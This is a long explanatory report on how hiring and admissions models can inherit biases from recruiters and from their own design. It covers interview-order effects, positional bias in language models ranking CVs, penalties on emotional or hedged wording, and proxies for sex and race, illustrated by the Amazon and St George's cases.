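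After one candidate got a yes, the next was about 6 percentage points less likely to get one in the grant program, where the average was 37%, and 13 points less likely at the consulting company, where it was 31%. Radbruch and Schiprowski also measured each candidate's quality using ratings from two other evaluators, who had seen that candidate alongside different people. Candidates also got lower ratings when they followed someone who was stronger by this measure. In the grant program, the quality of the candidate immediately before affected a candidate's rating about three times as much as that of the average other candidate.

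These effects persisted in the final decisions. A candidate's chance of a grant or a job offer fell by about a fifth for each extra yes given to the people interviewed just before them.

The previous candidate's influence roughly halved when the interviews were at least an hour apart and almost disappeared when a night separated them. It also weakened as interviewers saw more people, falling from about 10 points early in a grant workshop to about 3 at the end. Interviewers with more training or more workshop experience were just as susceptible to it.

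Radbruch and Schiprowski interpret this as a contrast effect, in which interviewers judge a candidate against others they remember, especially the most recent one. Recency therefore affects the standard of comparison, but this doesn't imply that the last candidate of the day has an advantage. A mediocre candidate benefits from following a weak one, whatever the time of day.

Simonsohn and Gino (2013), in *Daily Horizons*, found a similar pattern but explained it differently. They analyzed 9,323 interviews by 31 interviewers at an American business school. The interviewers saw an average of 4.5 applicants a day and scored them from 1 to 5. When the average score earlier in the day was 0.75 points higher, the next applicant's score was about 0.075 points lower. An applicant would have needed about 30 more points on the GMAT, the business-school entrance test, to make up the difference.

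Simonsohn and Gino attribute this to "narrow bracketing", in which interviewers treat each day's candidates as a separate set and avoid giving too many of them high or low scores. They argue against a contrast effect because the interviewers' scores for specific qualities, such as communication skills, showed no significant pattern. The effect on overall scores also grew during the day, whereas the previous candidate's influence shrank in Radbruch and Schiprowski's data.

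Both explanations could be right. Radbruch and Schiprowski found that the other candidates the interviewer saw, including later ones, had a separate, weaker effect, which would fit an informal target for the number of yes votes.

Simonsohn got the business-school data through Gino, who has since been accused of falsifying data in other papers. She denies the accusations. Simonsohn wrote in 2023 that he believed these data were genuine, in a post on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators report where their joint data came from. He had checked the files' timestamps and confirmed that many of the applicants had attended the school, but the admissions office no longer had the original records. The larger German study doesn't depend on these data.

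### When a model could learn from the order

Suppose an employer interviews 1,000 applicants with a referral from a current employee and 1,000 without one, and the two groups are equally good. The recruiters have a recency bias. They say yes to 30% of the people they see in the first half of the day and 50% of those they see in the second half, whom they remember better. The employer doesn't record the order of the interviews, and it trains a model to predict who got a yes.

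| Order of interviews | Referred applicants seen early | Yes rate, referred | Yes rate, others | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 500 of 1,000 | 40% | 40% | None |
| Referred applicants usually first | 800 of 1,000 | 34% | 46% | 12 points |

If recruiters interview candidates in random order, recency bias only adds noise. If referred applicants usually go first, a referral becomes a proxy for an early interview. The model would then score every new applicant with a referral 12 points lower, even before an interview.

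Even when candidates are seen in random order, the two groups' rates will differ a little by chance. With 1,000 people in each group, the gap would have a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. If the developer trained the model only on the latest tenth of the records, leaving 100 people in each group, the standard deviation would rise to about 7 points. Training on recent records can make sense when a job has changed, but it leaves fewer cases over which the chance effects of interview order can cancel out.

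An employer could avoid the 12-point error by recording each interview's place in the day. A developer could then compare referred applicants with others seen at the same time. Both groups would have a yes rate of 30% early in the day and 50% later. This would not work if every referred applicant went first, because there would be no other applicants seen at the same time. Radbruch and Schiprowski were able to reconstruct the interview order from the consulting company's records.

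A contrast effect leaves a pattern in the decisions only if some kinds of applicant tend to come after stronger candidates than other kinds do. Suppose one kind comes right after a candidate who got a yes half the time, and another kind only a fifth of the time. The consulting company's 13-point penalty would then make their yes rates differ by 0.3 × 13, or about 4 points. Tests on both German datasets found no sign that the organizers had sorted candidates by quality, so a model trained on those decisions would probably learn little from the order.

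But random order may not remove the whole effect. Radbruch and Schiprowski found that the previous candidate mattered more when the two candidates shared traits such as sex and field of study. If interviewers compare engineers mainly with other engineers, and the engineers are stronger than average, each engineer faces a tougher comparison whatever the order. Because the résumé shows the field of study, a model could learn to underrate engineers slightly. This is an inference from Radbruch and Schiprowski's theory of memory, not one of their results.

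*AI-Moderated Decision-Making* (Echterhoff, Yarmand and McAuley, 2022) is the closest work on models. It used 26,174 decisions by 117 reviewers of applications to a US graduate program. One of its models predicted admission from 305 facts about each applicant, without information about the order in which reviewers read the files. Another, a neural network designed for sequences, also received the reviewer's previous decisions and learned to simulate the next one.

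Echterhoff and colleagues therefore treat the first model as free from the influence of earlier decisions. This is justified only if the reading order was unrelated to the applicants' features, but the reviewers could read the files in any order they liked. The model also learned from the admissions committee's final decisions, which depended partly on the reviewers' ratings, so an order effect could have reached it through those ratings.

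The size of the order effect is also unclear. The more files reviewers had rejected since their last acceptance, the less likely they were to accept the next one (correlation of −0.25). A contrast effect should do the opposite, making the next applicant look better. The correlation could mean only that some reviewers were stricter than others, since strict reviewers produce long runs of rejections.

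### The latest job and the career gap

A model can learn an excessive preference for the latest job much more easily than a bias from interview order, because a résumé lists jobs with their dates. Suppose a recruiter gives an applicant for an accounting post 8 points if their latest job was in accounting and 2 points if only an earlier one was. Someone who spent ten years as an accountant and the past year driving a delivery van gets 2 points, while someone who moved into accounting a year ago gets 8. A model trained on many such ratings will learn the same weights, and neither randomizing the interview order nor adding more of these ratings will change them.

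The weights may be justified. Skills fade and software changes, so the latest job may well be more informative than one from ten years ago. The employer would need to know how the two kinds of applicant perform to tell whether weights of 8 and 2 reflect bias or good judgment.

A recent career gap is the extreme case, because the latest entry in the work history is missing. Here too, it is hard to tell whether a penalty is a bias. *BiasLab* (2026), a study of language models' attitudes to workplace questions, reports that its authors knew of no published study that had directly established whether people with employment gaps perform as well as others once hired.

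*BiasLab* gave ten models the statement that a candidate with a résumé gap performs as well as one without, and also the opposite statement. Across both, all ten leaned towards equal performance, GPT-5.2 most strongly and DeepSeek V3.2 least. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B slightly disagreed with the first statement, so their overall lean came from rejecting the second. This is weak evidence about hiring, because a model that endorses a general statement may still prefer the résumé without a gap. The test also doesn't show what a model would learn from recruiters who penalize gaps.

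### Language models and the candidate listed first

General language models can favor a candidate because of their place in a list, without having learned this from any employer's records. They usually favor the first candidate, which is primacy bias, the opposite of recency bias. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026), 22 models chose between pairs of CVs for 70 professions, and most of them substantially favored the candidate listed first. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four models on 210 résumés and also found that reversing the order of a pair could change which candidate a model chose.

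Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, compared the effect of order with the effects of race and sex. They sent 40,726 requests to five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, about applications for jobs, loans and emergency medical care. They chose their main test before collecting the data. In rankings of four applicants, the one listed first gained an average of 0.11 places, or about one place in every nine rankings. This was 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect on the rankings. Order seems to matter at least as much as race or sex, but the margins of error are too wide to establish that it matters more.

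When the four applications differed only in names that suggested different races, the models ranked them equal every time. The instructions allowed ties, and the models used them whenever the qualifications were identical, including when the only difference was a hobby or a neighborhood. These comparisons can't reveal a preference, so the ties aren't evidence that the models were fair or that they had recognized a test and were hiding a preference. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore estimated the demographic effects from rankings in which the applicants' qualifications differed.

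An apparent preference for the first candidate may also be a preference for a label. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system that performed especially well when the right résumé came first, mainly because the first résumé was labeled "A". Rozado similarly found that several models slightly favored "Candidate A" over "Candidate B" when these labels replaced the candidates' names.

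Some models show recency bias under certain conditions. In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) asked three older models, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B, to compare résumés of similar quality. The models tended to choose the first résumé when both were strong and the second when both were weak. Yin and colleagues know of no such switch in people and conclude that the models aren't simply repeating human habits from their training text. That is plausible, though researchers may not have looked for the switch in people.

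The order can also make a model choose the worse candidate. In an example from Yin and colleagues, a model values one option at 5.0 and another at 5.1, and adds 0.2 to whichever comes first. Whichever option is shown first therefore always wins. Asking again with the order reversed exposes the problem, but each option wins once, so the result is a tie.

Yin and colleagues suggest asking the model many times in both orders, with some randomness in its answers. If this randomness adds between −0.4 and 0.4 to the first option's value, the model chooses the better option 87.5% of the time when it comes first and 37.5% when it comes second. The average, 62.5%, shows the model's real preference. In the experiments, this method showed that models had a preference in some apparent ties. In one of these, a model chose one résumé 1.5 times as often as the other.

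If an employer lists applicants by application date and later trains its own model on a language model's choices from those lists, the new model can learn the order effect. Early applicants would do better, and any feature associated with applying early would gain value, just as the referral lost value in the earlier example. Shuffling the list for each request would prevent this, although individual applicants would still gain or lose by chance from their position.

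Shuffling doesn't correct bias caused by who else is on the list. In *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, Valkanova and Yordanov (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to choose candidates for several jobs, including nurse. One nursing candidate had three years' experience of clinical decision-making and six of patient care, and the other had six and three. They then added a third candidate with two and five years, who had less of both kinds of experience than the first candidate but more patient care experience than the second. A consistent recruiter would ignore the third candidate, but both models became more likely to choose the first.

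The attraction effect appeared in all six occupations with GPT-3.5 and in five of the six with GPT-4. Valkanova and Yordanov averaged the results over every possible order, so a preference for a particular place in the list can't explain them. Warning the models about the effect didn't remove it. Psychologists have found the same effect in people choosing between job candidates, so the models resemble human recruiters in this respect, though this doesn't show where the models' bias came from. Both models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently. An employer can avoid the problem by having the model score each applicant separately, without a third candidate for comparison.

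## Affective bias and the penalty on emotional language

Emotion can affect a hiring decision through the recruiter's feelings or through the tone of what the applicant or a referee wrote. A hiring model usually has only the text, so it can learn an affective bias only if recruiters' feelings correlate with something in the file. There is decent evidence that this sometimes happens, but much less evidence that models penalize emotional language.

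### Excitement, liking and mood

Some recruiters openly judge applicants by their own feelings. Rivera (2015), in *Go with Your Gut*, found that interviewers judged applicants by how excited they felt about them. For this research, described in *Emotions at Work* (Rivera, 2020), Rivera interviewed 120 people who hired graduates for top investment banks, consultancies and law firms. Rivera asked them no questions about emotion, but nearly 80% brought up their own feelings as a way of judging applicants. Fewer than a quarter named competence, intelligence or a technical skill as the most important criterion.

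Rivera distinguishes excitement from liking. One lawyer liked most interviewees but advanced only those who were exciting. The usual sources of excitement were a similar background, shared leisure interests and the applicant's own enthusiasm. A model can learn the first two from a résumé, which often lists schools and hobbies. It can learn the third only if the enthusiasm shows in a cover letter or the employer records the interview.

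These are people's own accounts of how they decide, at firms that told interviewers to look for cultural fit, so the accounts don't show how much excitement changed the outcome. They also give no reason to expect a penalty on emotion, since enthusiasm helped.

Experiments show that moods unrelated to the applicant also affect judgments. Baron (1987), in *Interviewer's Moods and Reactions to Job Applicants*, put participants in a good, neutral or bad mood before they interviewed an accomplice who posed as an applicant and gave standardized answers. Participants in a good mood rated the applicant higher and made more favorable hiring decisions than those in a bad mood. Forgas (2011), in *She just doesn't look like a philosopher*, asked 246 people to recall happy or sad events before forming an impression of someone. A good mood strengthened the halo effect, in which an irrelevant trait influences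 the overall judgment, and a bad mood removed it.

### The wording of references and reviews

Research on the wording of references mostly compares men with women, and it covers assertiveness, warmth and ability more than emotion. *Gender and letters of recommendation for academia* (2009) found that referees described women as more communal (kind, helpful) and less agentic (assertive, independent) than men. Communal descriptions were associated with worse hiring decisions.

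Later results are mixed. *Assessing Gender Bias in Particle Physics and Social Science Recommendations* (Bernstein, Macy and colleagues, 2022) analyzed 2,206 letters and did not find women described as more communal or less agentic than men. In particle physics, referees called women "brilliant" nearly three times as often as men. Male referees in that field also used fewer negative emotion words about women than about men.

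Hochleitner, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *How Tinted Are Your Glasses*, studied almost 9,000 reference letters for economists seeking their first academic job. Women were 3.6 percentage points less likely than men to get a letter that stressed ability and 2.3 points more likely to get one that stressed hard work. Letters that stressed hard work were associated with worse placements for women, although women placed better than men overall. In two experiments, the letter that stressed ability was the most effective, especially for women. A model trained on such choices would probably learn to score "talented" above "diligent", which would hurt women wherever referees are more likely to call men talented and women diligent.

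Employers may use performance reviews as training labels for hiring models, so bias in the reviews matters. *From dependable to panicky how evaluations reinforce gender barriers in leadership* summarizes a study of 4,344 leadership assessments at the US Naval Academy, in which assessors picked words from a fixed list. Women received about as many positive words as men but more negative ones, including some about emotion, such as "temperamental". However, Correll, Weisshaar and colleagues (2020), in *Inside the Black Box of Organizational Life*, found that managers at a technology company were equally likely to describe men and women in assertive terms.

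The same wording can also have different effects depending on whom it describes. In *Gender stereotypes, language and performance*, Della Giusta, Jaworska and colleagues (2026) examined 1,054 written reviews at an international services company and found that assertive descriptions helped women's ratings more than men's. A model with a single weight for each word would not capture this difference.

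### How a word gets a negative weight

A model takes numbers as input, so the developer must first convert the text. The simplest method records which words each application contains. Hochleitner and colleagues used a common refinement, which counts how often each word appears in a letter and gives less weight to words that are frequent across all letters.

Suppose an employer has 1,000 old résumés for accounting posts, of which recruiters passed 200 and rejected 800. For each word, the developer divides its share among the passed résumés by its share among the rejected ones. The word's weight is the natural logarithm of that ratio. (This is a basic form of a method called naive Bayes.)

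| Word | Passed résumés with the word | Rejected résumés with the word | Ratio | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reduced | 60 (30%) | 160 (20%) | 1.5 | +0.41 |
| month-end | 40 (20%) | 80 (10%) | 2.0 | +0.69 |
| proud | 16 (8%) | 80 (10%) | 0.8 | −0.22 |
| thrilled | 10 (5%) | 80 (10%) | 0.5 | −0.69 |

Two new applicants describe the same achievement. One writes, "Reduced the month-end close from ten days to four." The other writes, "Thrilled and proud to have reduced the month-end close from ten days to four." Assume all the other words are equally common in both sets of résumés and so have no effect.

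The odds of passing start at 200 to 800, or 0.25, and each word multiplies them by its ratio. The first applicant's odds are 0.25 × 1.5 × 2 = 0.75, which is a 43% chance of passing. The second applicant's odds are 0.75 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.30, or a 23% chance. The two emotional words nearly halve the applicant's chance, even though nobody wrote a rule against them.

The negative weights may reflect applicants' inexperience rather than recruiters' dislike of the tone. New graduates may write "thrilled" more often than experienced accountants, and recruiters may have rejected them for lack of experience. A model that fits all its weights together, with years of experience among the features, can largely separate the two explanations. The word-by-word method can't, and it also penalizes the same tone twice if people who write "thrilled" tend to write "proud" as well.

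Models that use embeddings have no separate weight for each word. Texts with a similar tone tend to have similar embeddings, so a penalty can extend to "overjoyed" even if no past applicant used it.

### Passing moods and steady dislikes

Suppose recruiters have good and bad days equally often, résumés arrive at random, and recruiters pass 20% of ordinary résumés whatever their mood. The table shows three ways they might treat equally good résumés with an emotional tone.

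| Recruiters' reaction to emotional résumés | Pass rate on bad days | Pass rate on good days | Average | What a model learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes with mood in both directions | 10% | 30% | 20% | Nothing about tone |
| Steady dislike | 10% | 10% | 10% | A penalty |
| Warmer on good days only | 20% | 30% | 25% | A bonus |

The effects of mood average out in the first case but not in the third, and the halo effect in Forgas's experiment resembles the third. If a good mood makes recruiters overrate graduates of a famous university and a bad mood only stops them from doing so, recruiters still overrate those graduates on average.

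Moods can also affect decisions by changing which qualities reviewers value. In *Clouds Make Nerds Look Good*, Simonsohn matched 682 university applications, each read by two reviewers, to the cloud cover on the day of each review. In a regression that predicted the reviewers' recommendations, the weight on academic ratings was 1.80 on cloudy days and 1.46 on sunny ones, while the weight on social ratings, such as leadership, was 1.11 on cloudy days and 2.40 on sunny ones. The overall rate of positive recommendations was no lower on cloudy days.

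Applicants reviewed in different weather were similar, so a model trained on all the recommendations would learn weights between the sunny-day and cloudy-day ones. Cloud cover averaged 7.9 on a scale of 0 to 10, so the weights would be closer to the cloudy-day ones, and the effect of reviewers' mood on those days wouldn't average out.

Simonsohn suggests that clouds also bring studying to mind, so mood may not be the explanation. The statistical evidence is thin too. Reviewers favored more academic students on cloudy days than on sunny days, but the difference was only just significant (p = 0.041). *Here are just some of the factors that have been published* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, argues more generally that researchers have claimed large, consistent effects for so many irrelevant influences that the effects can't all exist at once.

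### Ready-made scores for text, faces and voices

A hiring model can get a bias about tone from ready-made software its developers add, as well as from the employer's recruiters. This software might be a sentiment scorer, which rates how positive a text is, or an emotion scorer, which estimates how much joy or anger it expresses. In 2018, Kiritchenko and Mohammad tested 219 such systems on 8,640 sentences designed to reveal bias by race or sex. Several consistently gave slightly higher emotion scores to sentences about one race or one sex. The systems had been built to analyze tweets rather than job applications.

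Ignoring context causes further errors. Bernstein and colleagues point out that word lists don't account for context, and more than three-quarters of the vocabulary in the letters they studied wasn't on any of the lists they used. Della Giusta and colleagues had linguists mark assertive language by hand because automatic classifiers could not identify it in context. A scorer that only counts negative words could mark down a hospice nurse for writing about pain and death, which are part of the job.

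Some systems also score recorded interviews. Xiao (2025), in *Secondary Bounded Rationality*, reports that they assess tone of voice and tiny facial movements. Xiao also asserts that résumé scanners penalize nonstandard writing styles, but the article is theoretical and doesn't test this.

In a simulated hiring task, Abel and Deitz (2008), in *Smiling, Job Qualifications, and Ratings of Job Applicants*, found that participants were more likely to hire smiling applicants and rated them higher on other qualities. A model trained on such ratings could inherit the raters' preference for smiles if its features included facial expressions. If the software that scores expressions mistook a neutral face for an angry one, the error would come from that software rather than the raters, and better hiring data might not remove it. Abel and Deitz studied only people, so their experiment doesn't show that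 any model has learned this bias.

### Do models penalize emotional language?

The most direct evidence on tone comes from general language models. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs. Nine of the models then scored the applications from 1 to 10. The researchers measured 19 features of the letters and estimated how each related to the scores when the models were given only the letter.

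All nine models gave lower scores to letters that an emotion classifier rated as angrier, but also to letters it rated as more neutral, so they did not penalize emotion in general. All nine rewarded assertive wording, and those that rewarded it most tended to reward energetic wording least, which suggests a preference for calm confidence.

The result for anger is weaker than it first appears because the letters contained so little of it. They were persuasive and almost uniformly cheerful, with an average sentiment of 0.996 on a scale from −1 to 1. On average, joy and neutral tone made up about 94% of the classifier's ratings, while anger and four other emotions shared the remaining 6%. The study therefore compared letters with slight traces of anger, not angry letters with calm ones. It also didn't vary tone while holding everything else fixed, so other differences between the letters could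 explain part of the result. Tone mattered less than content, and the strongest influence by far was how closely the letter matched the job advertisement.

Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025), in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified*, did vary the style alone. They wrote confident and hedged answers to 100 interview questions, checking that the content stayed the same. The hedged versions added phrases such as "I think" and "perhaps". Seven language models gave the confident answers an average of 3.28 out of 5 and the hedged ones 2.61, about 20% less. (The paper's abstract gives 25.6%, apparently because it measures the gap against the lower score.)

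This is good evidence of a penalty on style, but hedging expresses uncertainty or politeness, not emotion. Kharchenko and colleagues worry that the penalty falls mainly on women. They cite a study in which women used 22.1 hedges per 1,000 words in job interviews and men used 20.3. The difference is about half a hedge in a 300-word answer, so a penalty on each hedge would hurt hesitant speakers of both sexes much more than it would disadvantage women relative to men.

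Neither study used a model trained on an employer's hiring record. The studies of references, moods and smiles show that people respond to tone and feeling, and the word weights show how a model could learn those responses. Amazon's abandoned tool did learn to favor certain assertive verbs, but that is not a penalty on emotion. It is therefore plausible but unproven that models learn such a penalty from recruiters. They could also learn to favor emotional language, since the recruiters Rivera interviewed valued enthusiasm.

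### When tone is a fair signal

A penalty on tone isn't always a bias. If an applicant writes angrily about a former manager in a cover letter, that may indicate how they would treat customers, and a company hiring someone to draft formal letters has good reason to care about formal writing. But the word "thrilled" in an accountant's cover letter probably indicates little about the quality of their accounts.

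As with a preference about the latest job, an employer would need performance data to tell whether the penalty is justified. A manager's impression of someone's "professionalism" would be a poor measure because it may reflect the same taste in style. Even with a better measure, the data would still have the selective labels problem.

Tone is becoming a less reliable signal as applicants use language models to write their letters. In Pagan and colleagues' study, the emotion classifier rated GPT-5's letters as 83% joy and 11% neutral, and Gemini 3 Flash's as 65% joy and 30% neutral, although both models wrote for the same candidates. An employer that scored those letters for enthusiasm would partly be measuring which model each applicant used.

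## Amazon, St George's and the failure of deleting sex and race from the data

People who warn that hiring models copy past bias usually cite Amazon, and sometimes St George's, a London medical school that had a similar scandal 30 years earlier. The school's program imitated its staff's decisions, including their discrimination. Amazon's tool marked down signs that an applicant was a woman, but the company has never explained what it trained the tool to predict, so it is much less clear that this bias came from recruiters.

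### What Amazon built

Nearly everything the public knows about Amazon's recruiting tool comes from five anonymous people who spoke to Reuters for Dastin's *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018). In 2014, a team in Edinburgh, which grew to about a dozen people, began work on software that could search the web for people worth recruiting. The tool scored candidates from one to five stars. The team built 500 models, each for a particular type of job and location, and taught them to recognize some 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The models were trained on résumés that people, mostly men, had sent to Amazon over ten years.

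By 2015 Amazon had realized that its hiring tool treated men and women differently for software and other technical jobs. The tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It gave little weight to common skills such as programming, which is reasonable because a skill that every applicant lists can't distinguish between them. But it favored verbs that male engineers used more often, such as "executed" and "captured".

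Amazon edited the models to make them neutral to these terms, but the people who spoke to Reuters said the models could still discriminate in other ways. The tool also recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and its results were almost random. Executives lost hope, and Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017. *Amazon Reportedly Killed an AI Recruitment System* (Meyer, 2018) gives discrimination as the only reason in its headline, but the almost random results would have made the tool useless even if it had been fair.

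Amazon said the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates". Dastin's sources said that recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied solely on them, and Amazon did not dispute that recruiters had looked at them. Dastin's report does not show that any particular woman lost a job because of the tool.

### Three explanations for the penalty on "women's"

Dastin doesn't say what label the models were trained on, and later accounts fill that gap differently. Axios' *Amazon's AI recruiter favored men* blames human prejudice, which the tool supposedly learned by emulating people. Meyer blames the mostly male pool of résumés. *Hiring Fairly in the Age of Algorithms* (2020) says the models were trained on data about Amazon's own workforce, not its applicants. Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, write that the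 model learned from hiring data that men were more likely to get hired.

To see why the label matters, suppose 9,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and the word "women's" appears in 40 résumés, all from women.

| What the model compares | Recruiters' decisions | What the data show about "women's" | Penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People hired and people rejected | 10% of men and 10% of women hired | 10% of résumés with the word led to a hire, and 10% of the rest | No |
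| People hired and people rejected | 10% of men and 5% of women hired | 5% with the word, 9.5% of the rest | Yes |
| People hired and the general public | 10% of men and 10% of women hired | The word is in 0.4% of hired people's résumés and 2% of the public's | Yes |

The first row shows that a mostly male pool alone doesn't produce a penalty when the model predicts who got hired. The penalty arises when women are hired at a lower rate than men, as in the second row. In the third row the recruiters are fair, but the model looks for people who resemble those already hired, few of whom are women. Goodman favors an explanation of this kind in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, arguing that software which looks for résumés like those in its training data is almost certain to reproduce the existing workforce. Amazon wanted to search the web for candidates, so it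 may well have compared its own applicants or staff with the wider public, but nobody has confirmed this.

When the data include few women, a model is also more likely to learn a pattern that arose by chance. If only ten of the résumés for one job in one city contained "women's", and recruiters hired 10% of everyone, the chance that they hired none of the ten would be 35%. With 500 separate models, this must have happened often, and it would fit the near-random results. But chance would also have made the word look good in some models. The penalties on the word and the colleges and the preference for men's verbs all disadvantaged women, so chance is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

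*Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) attributes the penalty mainly to unequal hiring rates. These could arise because past decisions measured applicants' quality badly, or because wider inequality had led men and women to behave differently. This explanation is plausible, but Dastin reports no hiring rates for either sex. The male majority among applicants is documented, but bias in the decisions of Amazon's recruiters is only inferred.

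The case is therefore good evidence that a model can detect sex from wording and act on it, but weak evidence that models learn prejudice from recruiters, and weaker still about cognitive bias. A model that favours people like past hires behaves as if it had status quo bias, but that preference would come from the developers' design, whatever the recruiters thought. If the recruiters did have status quo bias, the models should also have marked down men with unusual backgrounds, which prejudice against women would not explain. The report does not cover how the models scored such men.

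### The program at St George's

Each year in the 1970s, St George's Hospital Medical School in London rejected about three-quarters of its 2,500 applicants on their written applications alone. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean and one of the assessors, studied how the assessors chose applicants, then wrote a program to imitate them. He wanted to save time and hoped the program would treat applicants more consistently. *A Blot on the Profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, reports that by 1979 the program's scores had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial screening.

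In *A racist episode a necessary reminder*, Joe Collier (2020), then a senior lecturer, recalls seeing an administrator running the program in November 1986. He asked the administrator to enter one application twice, changing only the applicant's sex and ethnicity. As a white man, the applicant scored 19, low enough for an interview; as a non-white woman, the applicant scored 37, which was too high. An official inquiry later found that a non-European name added 15 points to an applicant's score and being a woman added 3 on average, which together make up the 18-point difference.

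Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that investigated racial discrimination. The commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. It published its report on 25 February 1988, according to *St Georges Medical School* (1988) in Hansard, the record of the UK Parliament, and the school accepted that the allegations were proven. As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or race. The school later offered places to three people it had turned down.

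The administrator had raised the problem in 1984, and a manager had told him to keep it confidential. An internal review also found the rules about names and birthplaces, but Franglen assured the reviewers that these came from data on past admissions and would make only a marginal difference. He offered the program's resemblance to past decisions as a reason to trust it.

Lowry and Macpherson conclude that the program was "not introducing new bias" but reflecting existing bias. Franglen's account of where the rules came from supports this, but the 90–95% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. IEEE Spectrum interprets it as the share of applications on which the program and the panel agreed. Even at 95%, they would have disagreed about 100 of 2,000 applicants, who could have included all 60 people affected. The panel may therefore have discriminated less or more than the program did.

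St George's also had a better record than most London medical schools. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. Lowry and Macpherson worried that other schools might therefore be discriminating more. Investigators could read the discrimination at St George's because the school had written it into a program.

### Rules written by hand

Franglen worked out the program's rules himself and adjusted them until its scores matched the panel's. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) makes the program sound more like a modern hiring model by describing the school's old admission files as "training data" that showed it which characteristics went with admission. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025) points out that systems now often find such correlations automatically.

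Franglen's method and supervised learning can produce much the same result. His method resembles the formulas that Dawes described, which remove a judge's inconsistency but keep the judge's policy. But somebody at St George's had to decide to include a rule about names, whereas a developer using supervised learning doesn't make that decision and may discover such a rule only by testing the finished model.

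St George's is better evidence than Amazon that software can continue discrimination by the people it imitates, but it shows little about the three cognitive biases. The program penalized applicants directly for their race and sex, which is discrimination against groups whatever the assessors' motives. Lowry and Macpherson remark that discrimination often has no explanation beyond "historical and cultural traditions", which sounds like status quo bias. But we can't tell from the scores whether the assessors disliked women and ethnic minorities or were simply used to admitting white men.

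### How a college and a club reveal an applicant's sex

The application form at St George's did not ask about race. The program inferred it from two proxies, the applicant's surname and place of birth. Franglen chose these proxies by hand, but a trained model can find its own. Developers sometimes try to make a model fair by deleting protected facts such as sex, an approach called "fairness through unawareness". *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) explains that this approach fails because the remaining features contain the same information.

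Suppose an employer has records of 8,000 men and 2,000 women who are equally good. Recruiters passed 30% of the men and 20% of the women, and ignored colleges and clubs. In these records, 10% of the women and 0.5% of the men attended one college that used to admit only women. A netball club had 20% of the women and 2% of the men as members, at the same rates whichever college they attended. The developer deletes the sex field and trains a model to predict who passed.

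| College on résumé? | Club on résumé? | Women | Men | Share who are women | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 1,440 | 7,801 | 16% | 28.4% |
| No | Yes | 360 | 159 | 69% | 23.1% |
| Yes | No | 160 | 39 | 80% | 22.0% |
| Yes | Yes | 40 | 1 | 98% | 20.2% |

The score in each row is the average of 30% and 20%, weighted by the numbers of men and women in that row. An applicant with both the college and the club gets almost the full penalty for being a woman, although the model is not given applicants' sex. The 199 men with the college, the club or both also lose points.

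Deleting the field did help most of the women in this example. On average the model scores women at 26.8% and men at 28.3%, a gap of 1.5 points, compared with 10 points in the recruiters' decisions. Amazon tried to neutralize particular terms. If the developer does the same here by deleting the college and retraining the model, the gap shrinks to about 1 point, all of it due to the club. But real applications contain many more than two clues. In the admissions experiment by Isley and colleagues, where the model had the full text, about nine-tenths of the gap remained.

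Parasurama and Sedoc measured how much résumés reveal about an applicant's sex, using 709,000 résumés from eight US technology firms. They matched men and women with similar degrees, experience and skills, so that a model couldn't rely on differences in occupation. Given one man's résumé and one woman's, a simple word-based model told them apart 85% of the time. Removing names, email addresses and links reduced this to 78%, and removing words such as "waitress" reduced it to 75%. Removing hobbies as well made no difference. A more advanced language model, given the same stripped résumés, was right 82% of the time. Its most useful clues included "Wellesley", a women's college, and Greek letters, which presumably came from fraternities and sororities.

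Parasurama and Sedoc then deleted the words that had been most useful to the language model. After 10,000 deletions, it guessed applicants' sex correctly 72% of the time, and after 40,000 it was close to chance, at 54%. A separate model that predicted which applicants got a callback stayed as accurate until accuracy in guessing sex fell to about 70%, then got worse. An employer could therefore remove a good deal of information about sex with little loss of accuracy in predicting callbacks. However, Parasurama and Sedoc didn't retrain the model that guessed sex after each deletion, and a retrained one might have found clues in the remaining words. Also, if the recruiters who decided on callbacks were biased, the second model may have lost some of its accuracy only because it could no longer copy their bias as well.

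Having a language model write the résumé doesn't necessarily hide the applicant's sex. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) tested German résumés written by language models, with identifying details removed and the wording made gender-neutral. A classifier could still identify sex 75% of the time for Qwen 8B's résumés, 90% for ChatGPT's and 92% for Gemini's, mostly from a small set of neutral words. Clues to ethnicity were weak in all of them, so a test for one trait is poor evidence about another.

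Deleting sex and race from the data can also disadvantage the people it is meant to protect, as it did Black and Hispanic applicants in Li and colleagues' exploration model.

After the St George's inquiry, the Commission for Racial Equality recommended adding a question about racial origin to the application form. Without that question, a medical school could count its minority students but not the minority applicants it had rejected. An employer can follow the same advice by keeping race and sex out of the model's features but storing them separately to compare how often the model passes applicants from each group.

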